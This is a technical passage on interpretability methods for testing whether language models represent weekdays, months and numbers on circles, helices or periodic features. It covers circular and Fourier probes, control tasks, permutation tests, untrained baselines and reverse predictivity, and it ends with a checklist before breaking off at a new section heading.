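For months, 12 replaces 7. To read off the day, one divides the angle of the point (x, y) by 2π/7 and rounds to the nearest whole number, counting 7 as 0. For example, an output of (−0.20, 0.90) has an angle of about 102.5 degrees. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so the result is 1.99, which rounds to day 2, Wednesday. Errors should be measured the short way round the circle, so that mistaking Sunday for Monday counts as one day, not six.

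With PCA, P has only ten weights, whereas a probe on the full activation would have thousands for each output. Even with five components, a probe fitted to only seven days could easily find a circle by chance, a problem discussed in the next section. PCA can also hide a real circle that varies less than other things in the activations. Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25, but they also searched only the top five components. Their result rules out a prominent circle in the earlier layers, but they could have missed one with less variance.

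The distance of (x, y) from the centre, its radius, is harder to interpret than the angle. Engels and colleagues had linked the radius to how strongly the concept is present, but every target of the circular probe has a radius of 1, so the fit discourages the radius from varying with strength. A small radius may instead mean that the activation is ambiguous between days. If an activation is equally compatible with Monday and Thursday, the least-squares prediction is the average of their two targets, which has a radius of 0.22 and an angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Someone who read only the angle would report Tuesday or Wednesday, though the activation gives no reason to choose either. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activations around the plane, the results suggested that its answers depend on the angle.

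Leaving out a whole day when fitting makes the test much stricter, because a probe fitted on all seven days fits both a perfect ring and a simplex perfectly. On a perfect ring, six days are enough to determine the probe, and it places the seventh correctly. In a simplex, the probe again predicts the average of the other six targets, which lies on the opposite side of the circle from the correct point, at a radius of 1/6.

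### One circle for each period

The last digits of whole numbers repeat in a cycle, as weekdays do, although the numbers themselves don't. A Fourier probe for the period T consists of two linear probes, one fitted to cos(2πn/T) and the other to sin(2πn/T), where n is the number. With T = 2, the sine is always zero, and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

Feucht and colleagues fitted such probes for every whole-number period from 1 to 150, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of prompts of the form "a+b=", with the sum as n. The probes reliably recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, starting in the middle layers. All six periods divide 100, so the position of n in each cycle depends only on its last two digits.

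Shorter periods can add linearly readable information that a circle of period 10 lacks. Odd and even digits alternate around the circle, so no linear map can read from it whether a number is even. For evenness to be linearly readable, the network must represent it in a separate direction. Evenness and the remainder after division by 5 together determine the last digit.

The decimal system is the obvious explanation for these periods, and Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Convergent Evolution* by training small transformers to add six-digit numbers in different bases. In base 10, probes on the trained network's number embeddings could perfectly read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spectrum had peaks at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that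 addition splits into separate problems for 2 and 5 in base 10, and for 3 and 5 in base 15, but can't be split this way in base 16 because 16's only prime factor is 2. This fits the three results but isn't the whole explanation, since knowing whether a sum is even should be just as useful in base 16.

The results also depend on the tokeniser. Fu and colleagues found clear periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a network that adds nine-digit numbers written as three-digit tokens, where each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the periods varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

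Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar periods in a network's outputs. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy on new sums. They then took the scores that each layer contributed to the possible answers and split them into waves. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

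For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raised the scores of all even answers, while a wave of period 520 raised those of answers near 108. Together, the five strongest waves gave 108 the highest score. The long waves came mostly from the MLP layers and the short ones from the attention layers. A copy of the network trained from scratch on addition used only long waves and was less accurate. When training started with the number embeddings of a pre-trained model, test accuracy rose to 100%.

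### The helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the circles with a line in the helix described at the start. They fitted the helix by predicting the activation from the number, whereas a probe predicts the number from the activation. Their fit has to account for the whole activation, while a probe can succeed by finding one direction that accounts for little of it. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced the activations at the token for a to 100 principal components and used linear regression to predict these from the terms of the helix. They tried every combination of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

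They tested the fit by patching in the helix's prediction for *a* instead of a stored activation. For comparison, they also patched in the activation's first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but not the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial. The table shows how much each patch raised the score of the right answer in GPT-J, as a percentage of the rise from patching in the whole activation. Each figure is from the best layer for that method.

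| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the whole activation, more than the nine directions of greatest variance did. Most of this came from the circles, since leaving out the line reduced the effect only slightly. But the helix did worse than the nine directions on three of the six tasks. One of these three, finding x when x − a = 0, only requires the model to repeat a, yet the helix achieved just 68% of the full effect. The activation must hold other information that the model uses to identify the number.

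The fit also passed some checks against overfitting. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and it still outperformed the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the flexibility of nine terms doesn't explain the result by itself. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, and the omitted numbers fell in roughly the correct positions, with 93 between 89 and 95.

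A model that could add along a line might also use circles because the line is too imprecise for exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. Over this range, that fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6, enough to turn 47 into 45 or 49. When they added numbers using their positions on the line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. Circles with short periods can supply the exact last digit, so the line only has to be roughly right. This explains why circles would help, but not how training produces them.

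### Reading the exact number

The same point explains a dispute about how precisely language models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact integer from its input embedding in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. These models have one token, and therefore one input embedding, for each integer from 0 to 999, so a probe tested on 42 cannot have seen 42 in training.

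Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by giving every number n a fixed code s(n), a list of sines and cosines of n. It learns two matrices, A and B, and scores each candidate n by

score(n) = (A s(n)) · (B h),

where h is the embedding. The highest score wins. The code for 42 exists whether or not 42 was in the training set, so the probe can choose a number that it has never seen.

They fitted the probe 20 times, each time holding out a different twentieth of the numbers. It recovered the held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the models and consistently beat a linear probe, a logarithmic probe, and a probe of the same design that used a binary code. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings whose numbers had been shuffled.

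Kadlčík and colleagues take this as contradicting *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. But they scored the linear probe by rounding its output to the nearest integer, and a linear probe can predict a number's size very well and still fail that test, as the GPT-J example shows. The two studies are compatible if the activations encode a number's approximate size along a line and its exact value in waves. The binary probe is a fairer comparison for the sinusoidal probe, since the two differ only in how they encode numbers.

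OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings had no clear waves and the sinusoidal probe did poorly, yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. A failed sinusoidal probe therefore shows that a model doesn't represent numbers in this form, but not how accurately it can calculate with them.

The code s(n) contains many fixed frequencies that the probe can mix freely, so a good score doesn't show which frequencies, and therefore which periods, the model uses. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, replaced s(n) with waves whose frequency, height and offset the probe learns. They also used activations from ordinary sentences about time, medicine, cooking and arithmetic instead of isolated embeddings. On held-out numbers, accuracy exceeded 80% in most layers of six models, and most of the failures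 were in the first and last layers.

In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary sentences. A Fourier or circular probe that works on a single template may likewise rely on something specific to that template.

Single-output probes also have trouble with individual digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that plain linear probes performed poorly on three-digit arithmetic, but other probes accurately recovered the model's answers from its deeper layers.

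### Spikes in the spectrum

Fourier transforms are quicker than probes because they need no fitting. One takes the embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N − 1) in numerical order and computes, for each frequency ν,

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

A peak in ‖F(ν)‖² at ν = 1/10 means something in the embeddings repeats every ten numbers. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pre-trained language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in a text corpus. A count is a single quantity per number and can't usefully represent the last digit. The counts presumably have these peaks because people write round numbers more often.

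They compared the peaks with probes that predict the remainder of n after division by T. The score was Cohen's κ, which adjusts for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Scores are percentages, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on a transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on ten billion tokens of web text, scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. A 12-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, trained on the same text had a higher peak at period 10, but its probes stayed at chance.

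Their explanation starts from the fact that the total power at the period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) equals N times the variance between the average embeddings of the remainder classes. A peak therefore shows that the averages differ, but the embeddings within each class can still be scattered enough for the classes to overlap. The Fourier transform can detect the difference in averages because it pools all 1,000 numbers, while the probe has to classify each number separately. For example, suppose one direction holds a wave of period 10 whose amplitude is half the standard deviation of the noise. With 1,000 numbers, the peak would be about 60 times the noise level, but the last digit of any single number would be almost unreadable from that direction.

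When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks remained but the probes did no better than chance. Replacing each document's numbers with a sequence from other documents cut the score for the last digit from 85 to 29. When the model could see the words around each number but no other numbers, the score was 45. The peaks need only the overall frequencies of the numbers, but reading the last digit depends on the contexts in which the numbers appear.

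A circular probe can read a number's last digit even if the embeddings don't arrange the digits in a circle. Fu and colleagues also fitted a circular probe for T = 10 to the embeddings of their addition networks. It identified the last digit of 84% of held-out numbers in the network trained on nine-digit sums and 11% in the one trained on three-digit sums. They call the arrangement in the nine-digit network "clock-like". But the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, and a linear map could just as easily send ten equidistant clusters to ten points on a circle. Holding out individual numbers doesn't rule this out, because the training set still contains others with the same last digit. One would have to hold out every number ending in 7, for example, as with the missing weekday.

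### Choosing the period without fishing

The calendar fixes the period for weekdays and months, but researchers have to search for the period for numbers. A scan of 150 periods over 32 layers involves 4,800 pairs of probes, and the best pair will score well partly by chance. Researchers should therefore choose both the period and the layer on separate validation data.

Testing only the expected periods has the opposite problem. Fu and colleagues ran their remainder probes on eight pre-trained models for every T from 2 to 10, with ten-fold cross-validation over the numbers. These are the κ scores for four of the models, rounded to whole numbers.

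| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99 | −4 | 65 | 99 | 10 | −9 | 37 | −7 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 34 | 96 | 100 | 35 | −7 | 30 | −3 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 97 | −10 | 55 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 84 | 95 | 92 | 100 |

The scores for 2, 5 and 10 are nearly perfect everywhere, as expected. But Llama-3-8B also represents the remainder after division by 3, and a probe can read the remainder after division by 7 from DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model. Testing only 2, 5 and 10 would have missed both. The negative scores are probably due to testing the probes on numbers held out of training. A probe that relies on similarity to its training numbers will treat 48 like 47 or 49, but neighbouring numbers never have the same remainder.

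Scanning only whole-number periods leaves large gaps at the short end, which is why the scan by Feucht and colleagues couldn't have found the period of 2.5 that Zhou and colleagues reported. Evenly spaced frequencies, k/N for N numbers, cover the range better. There is no need to scan periods shorter than 2, because on whole numbers they produce the same values as longer ones.

The choice of N also affects the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a peak at period 2 with the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, but not when they added one more number. A Fourier transform of 361 values has no component with a period of exactly 2, so the power spreads over nearby frequencies. They therefore treated the spectrum as preliminary and relied on patching to confirm the period. A Fourier probe avoids this problem because it fits the chosen period directly.

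Long periods are the hardest to establish. Over the numbers 0 to 99, sin(2πn/100) has a correlation of −0.78 with n itself, so a probe for period 100 can get much of its score from an ordinary number line. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of long periods but chose 100 partly because people count in tens. In their fitted helix, the sine of period 100 overlapped with the linear term, while the other components were mostly at right angles. Testing numbers above 100 would help distinguish a line from a circle, since values on a line keep increasing while positions on a circle repeat.

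Reporting the whole spectrum is useful even when the period is known. Seven weekday centroids have only three possible periods: 7, 3.5 and 2.33 days. A perfect ring in calendar order has all its variance at 7 days, while a simplex has a third of its variance at each period. A straight line has 66% at 7, 20% at 3.5 and 13% at 2.33. A ring in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday would have all its variance at one of the shorter periods. A circular probe confined to that ring's plane and fitted only for a period of 7 would score zero.

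## Checking that the probe did not produce the order itself

A circular probe can place the seven days of the week on a perfect circle even if a network's activations don't hold them in any order. Collecting more sentences about each day doesn't remove this risk, because it only locates each day's centroid more precisely, and the evidence for an order still consists of seven points.

### Why seven points fit any order

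Seven centroids span six dimensions unless they happen to lie in a flatter arrangement, just as three points span a plane unless they lie on a line. A linear probe can give a weight to each of six independent directions and add a constant, so it has seven adjustable numbers for seven targets. Whatever targets y₀ to y₆ a researcher picks, the equations

w·cⱼ + b = yⱼ  (j = 0, …, 6)

have an exact solution, where cⱼ is the centroid for day j. A circular probe solves them once for the cosines and once for the sines. It reaches an R² of 1 for calendar order, alphabetical order or an order drawn from a hat.

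Engels and colleagues restricted their circular probe to five principal components, which removes less of this freedom than one might expect. The seven targets for one output add up to zero, so they form a point in a six-dimensional space. Five components let the probe match whatever part of that point lies in five of the six dimensions. Shuffling the days at random favours no dimension, so on average the probe misses a sixth of the variance and still gets an R² of 5/6. For n values and p components, the expected R² of a shuffled order is

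p / (n − 1)

as long as p is smaller than n. These are the expected scores on centroids that the probe was fitted to.

| Components | 7 weekdays | 12 months | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

For weekdays and five components, even the worst possible order scores 0.5. The cosine and sine targets are equally long and at right angles, so leaving out one dimension can remove at most half of their combined variance.

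Curved probes are even more flexible. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue for keeping probes to a limited family of simple functions, because a rich enough probe may succeed through its own capacity to learn. They prove that if such a family must also give the same results in any linear coordinate system, it must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. But a low-degree polynomial probe can still be too flexible for a small set. A quadratic probe on five components has 21 coefficients per output, enough to fit the twelve months in any order.

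### Predicting a day that the probe never saw

The researcher can expose this problem by leaving out a whole day, as described for the circular probe, but must refit both the PCA and the probe on the other six days. If the seven centroids form a simplex and the five components come from all of them, the prediction for the missing day depends on which direction the PCA happened to drop.

In a simplex, the missing centroid c is equally far from the other six. If m is the average of those six, c − m is at right angles to every difference between them. Of the probes that fit the six days equally well, least squares with a small penalty picks the one with the smallest weights, and those weights lie entirely along these differences. The probe therefore gives c the same output as m, which is the average of the six training targets. All seven targets add up to zero, so if t is the correct target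 for the missing day, the average of the other six is −t/6. When Wednesday is the missing day, the predicted point is in the direction exactly halfway between Saturday and Sunday, at a sixth of the correct radius.

In a perfect ring, each centroid has the form

cⱼ = m + r(cos θⱼ · u + sin θⱼ · v),

where m is now the centre of the ring, r is its radius, θⱼ is the day's angle, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The outputs u·(h − m)/r and v·(h − m)/r fit the six training days exactly. No other probe with weights in this plane does so, because three points that are not on a line are enough to fix a linear map of a plane. The missing day has the same form as the others, so the probe predicts it correctly. It would do so even if the researcher had left out four days.

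Real centroids are probably a mixture. Suppose each centroid is a point on a ring plus a step in a direction of its own, with all the steps equally long and at right angles to each other and to the ring. Let q be the share of the variance between centroids that lies in the two circular components. A probe on the full activations, with almost no penalty, then puts the missing day at a radius of

(13q − 5) / (6q + 2),

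where a negative radius means the opposite side of the circle. The formula gives −1/6 for a simplex, where q is 1/3. It crosses zero when q is about 0.38, and reaches 0.5 at q = 0.6 and 1 for a pure ring. The radius therefore shows how strongly the ring dominates, while the angle is already correct for a fairly weak one.

Holding out sentences, rather than days, guards against quirks of particular sentences. Gupta and colleagues fitted a weekday subspace on 16,879 excerpts of web text and analysed another 32,799. This was enough for their question about the space between the days, but all seven days appear in both sets. In their prompts that combined a clock time with a day, 96% of the variance in the weekday plane lay between the days. The days are therefore well separated there, but the percentage would be the same if they went round the circle in any other order.

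### Comparing the calendar with other orders

A permutation test shows how unusual a held-out score is. The researcher assigns the days of the week to the seven positions on the circle in a different order, reruns the whole procedure and records the new score. The p-value is the fraction of all orders, including the calendar order, that score at least as well as the calendar order.

There are 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven positions, but many are equivalent. Starting the week on another day rotates the targets, and running it backwards reflects them. A linear probe can rotate or reflect its outputs to match, so neither change affects the score. This leaves 5,040 / (7 × 2) = 360 distinct cyclic orders, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003. Twelve months have 19,958,400 orders. Nobody needs to run them all, because a random sample of N other orders gives

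p = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (1 + N).

A minimum p-value of 1/360 is low enough for one test but not for many. If a researcher tests 32 layers and multiplies the best p-value by 32 to correct for trying them all, the result can't be lower than 0.089. It is better to record each order's best score across all the layers and compare those 360 scores. Smaller sets have higher minimums. The four seasons have only three cyclic orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/3, which is too high to be significant. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) had the same problem with three groups of posts, which allow only six relabelings, so no p-value could fall below 1/6.

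The shuffle has to relabel whole days, so that all the Tuesday sentences get the same new label. If the researcher shuffles labels among individual sentences instead, any activations that distinguish the days will score higher than the shuffled data, even if they form a simplex. The score must also be able to differ between orders. With the full activations and no held-out day, all 360 orders have an R² of 1, so the p-value is also 1. A low p-value shows only that the geometry reflects calendar order to some degree, which would also be true of an open arc or a straight line.

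### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) turned shuffling by value into a general method. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or adjective. They also built a control task, in which each distinct word is randomly assigned one of 45 labels and keeps it in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

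The activations came from ELMo, an older recurrent language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also learned 92.8% of the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

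The two probes also made different mistakes. The one with the hidden layer often labelled names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe created the distinction itself by combining two separate cues, a final "s" and the signs of a proper name.

The same idea works for numerical targets. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permuted the targets ten times, averaged the resulting errors and reported

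1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

A value of 0 means that the probe does no better on the real targets than on shuffled ones.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, after its own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task. That result would make the method the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the study's experiments pointed the opposite way. The objection is good because activations that identify a word also determine any label that depends only on the word.

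Weekdays are an extreme case. A linear probe on the full activations can learn every possible control task for seven well-separated days, so its selectivity is zero whether the days form a ring or a simplex. This correctly reflects that every order is readable, but it doesn't show how the days are arranged. Barez and colleagues likewise treat low selectivity as inconclusive about whether a property is present.

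A control task can also preserve a known shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Patching succeeded more often with earlier states, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Similarly, shuffling number labels only among numbers with the same digit count would show whether a probe detects anything beyond length.

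### Why an untrained network can pass

Another baseline is a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran linear probes on ELMo's two trained layers and on an untrained recurrent network that received the same word embeddings.

| Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

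A probe on ELMo's second layer is about as accurate as one on an untrained network, but its higher selectivity suggests that it relies less on recognising individual words.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random networks can do so well even for continuous quantities. Each unit in a random layer computes some curved function ψᵢ of the input x. A smooth quantity z can often be written as a weighted average of such functions,

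z(x) ≈ (1/d) Σ βᵢ ψᵢ(x),

where d is the number of units. This is already a linear readout of the layer. Because the units are random and independent, the squared error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k quantities, its expected total is at most

kK²R² / d,

where K is the largest output that a unit can produce and R (which has nothing to do with the score R²) measures how hard the quantities are to build from these functions. If the layer is wide enough, a linear probe can therefore read the quantities although the network has learned nothing about them. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but a real probe still has to find them from limited data.

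Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of representation that can both pass a linear probe, and propose three tests to tell them apart. In what they call a linear world model, the chosen quantities account for most of the variance in the activations. In a kernel machine, the quantities are just as readable but take up a small part of a much larger curved structure.

Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's inputs and outputs, measuring the share of the activations' variance that the quantities explain. Suppose a representation holds two quantities exactly, plus 998 unrelated directions with the same variance. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 2/1,000. With two quantities, the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the top two principal components. Dividing by this maximum makes networks easier to compare.

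Spectral concentration measures how well the quantities account for the leading principal components. For r independent quantities, the researcher takes the top r components, rescales them to equal variance and measures how much of that variance a linear function of the quantities explains. In the third test, which measures generalization, the researcher fits an ordinary probe under one condition and scores it under another.

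### The three tests on known and real networks

Kutluozen and colleagues first applied the tests to a simulation with two known quantities. They passed these quantities through 256 random cosine functions and then a small network. They compared untrained networks with networks trained to output the two quantities, some with weight decay. For the generalization test, they fitted the probe on data near the centre and scored it on data further out. The table shows the results for networks with 1,024 units.

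| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Generalization R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

About 100 units were enough for an untrained network to reach an ordinary R² near 1. Reverse predictivity clearly separated untrained from trained networks at every width, but the other two tests did so less clearly as width increased. Weight decay made a difference because reading a quantity from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so penalising large weights pushes the quantity into directions with more variance.

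The vision models they tested next have no such known ground truth, so they created SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals at known positions. Every layout appears in two visual styles, with 10,000 images in each. They probed six vision transformers and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, for the twelve position coordinates. Each cell gives the trained network's score, followed by that of an untrained copy. The last column gives the correlation when they fitted the probe on one style and tested it on the other.

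| Model | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
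| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The trained transformers score far higher than their untrained copies on reverse predictivity, but the best reaches only 38% of its ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues place the trained models between the two kinds of representation. They see no reason to expect twelve externally chosen coordinates to account for most of a general-purpose model's variance. In the DINOv3 family, the larger models did somewhat better on the ordinary probe, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance.

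They consider transfer between styles the strongest sign of learned structure, but this holds for only some models. CLIP's untrained copy transferred almost as well as the trained model, and ResNet-50's transferred better than its trained version. ResNet-50's untrained copy also beat the trained network's R² of 0.93 on the ordinary probe, so a researcher who had tested only the trained network would have credited that score to training.

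An untrained baseline needs its own ridge penalty. With the same fixed penalty for both networks, untrained DINOv3 base scored 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised its score to 0.66 and hardly changed the trained model's. The untrained features have much less variance, so a fixed penalty constrains their probe more. The scale of the activations also matters for transfer between the two styles. The raw R² of trained DINOv3 base fell to −58.8 because the scale had changed, although the predictions still correlated with the true positions.

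An untrained network can also score higher than a trained one on these tests. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, untrained DINOv3 base had a reverse R² of 0.61, while the trained model had 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so a random network scores well if its activations stay close to its input. On photographs of faces, the trained models were ahead again, reaching 28 to 36% of their ceiling, compared with 7 to 11% for the untrained models.

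### A perfect ring can fail the reverse test

Kutluozen and colleagues caution that their tests are linear, so a quantity scores low even when a network encodes it faithfully along a curve. For example, if the seven weekday centroids form a perfect ring, predicting them from the day's number, 1 to 7, gives a reverse R² of 0.33. Predicting them from the cosine and sine of the day's angle gives 1.

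The choice of encoding made a similar difference in the vision experiments. On 3D Shapes, another set of simple images, the trained DINOv3 model's reverse R² was 0.56 below that of untrained copies when the researchers encoded cyclic properties as sines and cosines, but 0.08 above it when they used plain index numbers. A low reverse score may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong shape.

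With the right encoding, reverse predictivity works well for small sets. A shuffled cyclic order has an expected score of 2/(n − 1), which is 1/3 for weekdays and 2/11 for months, however many dimensions the activations have, while an ordinary probe on the full activations scores 1 for every order. For weekday centroids, the reverse R² equals the share of variance at a period of seven days in a Fourier spectrum, so a perfect simplex scores exactly 1/3 in any order.

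The test should use centroids, the mean activation for each weekday. Individual activations also encode the rest of the sentence, so a low score on them is expected. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted their helix in reverse, predicting activations from numbers.

### Shapes that random vectors also form

The need for random baselines came up in a dispute over how language models represent categories. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, which the model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. They whitened these vectors, rescaling the space so that every direction had the same variance. They reported that the vector for "animal" was at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and that sibling categories formed simplices and similar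 many-cornered shapes (polytopes).

In December 2024, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues posted a critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, on the forum LessWrong. They ran the original code on emotions and found that joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated things, also produced right angles and simplices, as did an unembedding matrix with random, untrained values.

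Their explanation is that whitening pushes vectors towards right angles, and that high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Overlap between categories does the rest. Take three perpendicular unit vectors a, b and c, and let the made-up category that contains them have the vector p = (a + b + c)/3. Then

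p·(a − p) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

so the category is at right angles to the step from it to its own member, whatever a, b and c stand for. (The post defines the category vector as the sum, for which this equation fails, but the average repairs the argument.)

One of the criticised paper's authors had already replied in the comments on an earlier post by the critics, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The author said that the plot of joy and sadness had been made without estimating a vector for joy, and that estimating one gave a cosine of 0.22 between the two. The author also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and described new ones. Pairing categories with random parents made the right angles disappear, but shuffling the unembedding vectors while keeping the overlap between parent and child did not. When parent and child were estimated from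 separate halves of the data, which removes the overlap, only the real vectors kept their right angles.

The random parents are weak evidence. Lee and colleagues point out that a random parent is nearly perpendicular to the child, so the step from parent to child necessarily has a component pointing back along the parent. The split-data test is much better because it removes the overlap that produces right angles in made-up categories. The critics agreed that the new controls were better but still worried about steering a model using a space where opposites look unrelated. A later study, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), finds that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

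Seven random vectors of equal length in 4,096 dimensions are almost equally far apart, so we would expect the weekdays to form a simplex even in a network that had learned nothing about the week. Random vectors almost never form a ring in calendar order, so a ring seems to need more explanation than a simplex.

### A checklist

1. Count the values and the components, and compare the fitted R² with p/(n − 1).
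2. Leave out whole values, refit everything including the PCA, and report the angle and radius of each prediction.
3. Rerun the procedure, including the choice of layer, with whole values in other orders. Shuffle numbers only among those with the same digit count.
4. Repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network, with its own ridge penalty.
5. Predict the centroids from the cosine and sine, and compare the reverse R² with 2/(n − 1).
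6. Apply the fitted probe to new templates or notations without refitting it.

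## Telling a line, an arc, a circle and separate clusters apart

Centroids that stay in calendar order under all these controls could still lie along a line, an arc or a circle. Researchers often decide which by looking at a plot of two principal components, but such a plot can make a sequence with no particular bend look curved, and an open sequence look closed.

### Why PCA turns a sequence into an arch

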